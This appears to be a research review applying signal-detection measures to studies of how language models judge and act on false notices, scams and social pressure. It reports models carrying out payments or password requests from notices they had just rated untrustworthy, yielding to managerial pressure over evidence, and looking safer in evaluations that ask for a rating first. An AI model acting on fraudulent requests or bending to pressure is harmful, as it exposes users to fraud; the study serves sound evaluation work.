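In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings and inoculation messages make models better judges of what they read. Three models rated the credibility of texts from 1 to 7, and the researchers calculated AUC, which measures discrimination, and the change in c, the threshold for judging a text credible. They conclude that most interventions moved the threshold more than discrimination. The clearest case is LLaMA-3.1-8B, where three of the messages raised c by about 0.3 but changed AUC by less than 0.005. One of the three had nothing to do with misinformation, so almost any extra text may have made this model more doubtful.

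The general conclusion is weaker when both changes are measured in the same units. Converting AUC to d′ (a new calculation that assumes equal widths) shows that the threshold moved more than discrimination in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and message. Most of the exceptions come from Gemma-2-27B, whose discrimination moved more than its threshold with every message and sometimes got worse. A plain warning raised its d′ by about 0.30 and its threshold, c, by 0.09, while a message built around an AI-generated example lowered its d′ by about 0.30.

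These texts also make a poor test of discernment. The researchers asked other models to write misleading stories, but of the 150 they checked, 114 were true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. AUC therefore measured how well models separated AI-written stories from official guidance, rather than true stories from false ones.

### From ratings to actions

Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 definitely false notices for the main experiment and paired each with a genuine one. The model first rated a notice, and a user then asked it to act on the notice with simulated tools for web forms, payments, messages and calendars. Some notices contained requests for passwords or money, and others contained false schedules, locations or procedures.

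When d′ and c are calculated for actions, the signal is a genuine notice and the response is the model acting on it. Without a warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 89% of genuine notices and 29% of false ones. The z values are 1.23 and −0.55, so d′ is 1.78 and c is −0.34. After a warning about fraudulent notices, the rates were 48% and 7%. The z values are −0.05 and −1.48, so d′ is 1.43 and c is +0.76. The d′ and c values in the table are all new calculations.

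| Model | Acts on genuine notices | Acts on false notices | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 89% → 48% | 29% → 7% | 1.78 → 1.43 | −0.34 → +0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% → 78% | 75% → 53% | 1.08 → 0.70 | −1.21 → −0.42 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99% → 92% | 72% → 52% | 1.74 → 1.35 | −1.45 → −0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% → 97% | 83% → 79% | 1.37 → 1.07 | −1.64 → −1.34 |

(A fifth model, Qwen3-14B, acted on nearly everything, so its d′ is too uncertain to be useful.)

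The warning made Gemini stricter but not more selective. Its threshold, c, rose by 1.10 (95% interval roughly 0.88 to 1.32), and its d′ fell by 0.35, which could be due to chance (−0.79 to +0.08). The ratio of genuine to harmful actions rose from about 3 to 7, but that ratio improves whenever a model becomes stricter. If d′ had stayed at 1.78, the higher threshold would have given a ratio of about 11.

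The other three models also had a lower d′ with the warning. Unequal curve widths could explain these drops, but there is no sign of an improvement. Yet the warning raised the AUC of the credibility ratings in all five models. Anyone who measured only the ratings would have concluded that the warning improved discernment.

The warning could still be worthwhile. If one notice in ten were false, it would prevent 22 harmful actions per 1,000 notices and block 369 legitimate ones. To justify the warning at that rate, a harmful action would need to do about 17 times as much damage as a missed task. The warning told models to verify such claims through an official channel, but none of the simulated tools allowed that. In practice, an assistant that could check might carry out more of the genuine requests.

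Models also acted on notices they had just rated untrustworthy (3 or lower). Gemini did so 27% of the time, Qwen3-14B 99% and the other three 63% to 73%. When the researchers added spelling errors and other signs of a scam, average ratings fell by 0.96 points, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Similarly, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues followed an adviser they had rated unreliable.

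The user's request explains much of this gap. When users only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it as it saw fit, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and legitimate actions fell about as much. Among notices rated 3 or lower, the rate of harmful actions dropped from 67% to 27%. The scoring also didn't distinguish a model that acted silently from one that acted and warned the user.

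### Separating evidence from pressure

A model may go along with a request because it contains good reasons or because somebody insists. On questions without an agreed answer, d′ and c can't separate these. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, vary the two influences independently. Each of their 36 scenarios has four versions, with or without a relevant new fact and with or without pressure from somebody such as a manager or customer. The response to evidence is

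E = ½ · (effect of the fact without pressure + effect of the fact with pressure)

and the response to pressure, P, is the corresponding average for adding pressure. For choices and recommended actions, both run from −1 to 1, where positive values mean movement in the intended direction.

When Qwen3-8B chose whether to support a conclusion, it responded more to evidence (0.35) than to pressure (0.12). When it recommended an action, it responded to pressure (0.18) but not reliably to evidence (−0.04). This fits the gap between ratings and actions, although Llama 3.1 did not show the same pattern.

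Strictly speaking, neither E nor P measures discernment or credulity, because the scenarios don't test whether a model accepts false evidence. The estimates also depend heavily on the comparison. The effect of pressure on Qwen's choices was +0.08 compared with a neutral message, but −0.13 compared with a message that encouraged careful judgement.

Telling a model to resist pressure can also make it overcorrect. With such an instruction, Gemma3-12B's probability estimates followed pressure less but moved more overall, with some of the movement now in the opposite direction. This would have registered as a success on a score that counted only how often the model gave in.

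### What changes when the participant is a model

Tests of AI models also need both true and false items, and the items need to be matched. In one pair that Kanaan and colleagues used for training, the false notice is a demand for a financial aid form by 5 p.m. and the genuine one is an invitation for students to attend a volunteer fair, so a model could tell them apart by urgency alone.

Practice and fatigue matter less for models than for people, because a model can start every trial with no memory of the others, so the same notice can appear in every condition. But repeated trials of one model can't be counted as separate participants. In Guo and Cui's tests, Qwen and Gemma made the same choice in all three runs about 98% of the time, so further runs would have added little. Testing more items and models would add much more. So Laubrock's main test treats the six model families as the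 sample, however many texts each one judged.

The test items may also have been in the models' training data. In the study by Kanaan and colleagues, LLaMA rated real news an average of 2.18 points higher than false claims from fact-checking archives, but rated official guidance only 0.38 points higher than the AI-written stories. The researchers suspect that some of the larger gap comes from LLaMA recognising the archived claims.

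Asking a model for a judgement can change its later behaviour, and the assumption that it doesn't is the one that fails most seriously. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the credibility question, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average (95% interval 13 to 18). The rise was 27 points for requests involving passwords or payments and 7 points for the rest. Gemini's rate rose from 29% to 48%. An evaluation that asks for a rating first can therefore make a model look safer than it will be in use.

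A further experiment, which used 204 real scams and false claims, shows the effect on d′. The researchers also tested versions of two models that they had trained to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones. The values of d′ and c are again new calculations.

| Model | Rating first? | Acts on genuine requests | Acts on harmful requests | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 97.5% | 92.2% | 0.54 | −1.69 |
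| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 97.5% | 77.5% | 1.20 | −1.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.44 | −1.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 97.5% | 86.8% | 0.84 | −1.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | No | 99.3% | 70.9% | 1.91 | −1.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Yes | 96.6% | 27.3% | 2.43 | −0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | No | 99.0% | 43.8% | 2.48 | −1.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | Yes | 83.9% | 15.5% | 2.01 | +0.01 |

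In the untrained models, the rating question reduced harmful actions without reducing genuine ones, so d′ rose. The exact values are uncertain because the rates for genuine requests are close to 100%, but the question apparently improved discernment, whereas the warning did not. Training raised d′ much more, although Llama's improvement without the rating question varied widely between training runs.

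Kanaan and colleagues describe the trained models' protection as weaker without the rating question. For Gemma, the weakness was in its threshold (c), which was −1.09 without the question and +0.01 with it, while its discernment (d′) was no lower without the question. Developers who plan to use such a model without a rating step should therefore test it without one, and could raise its threshold before trying to improve its discernment.
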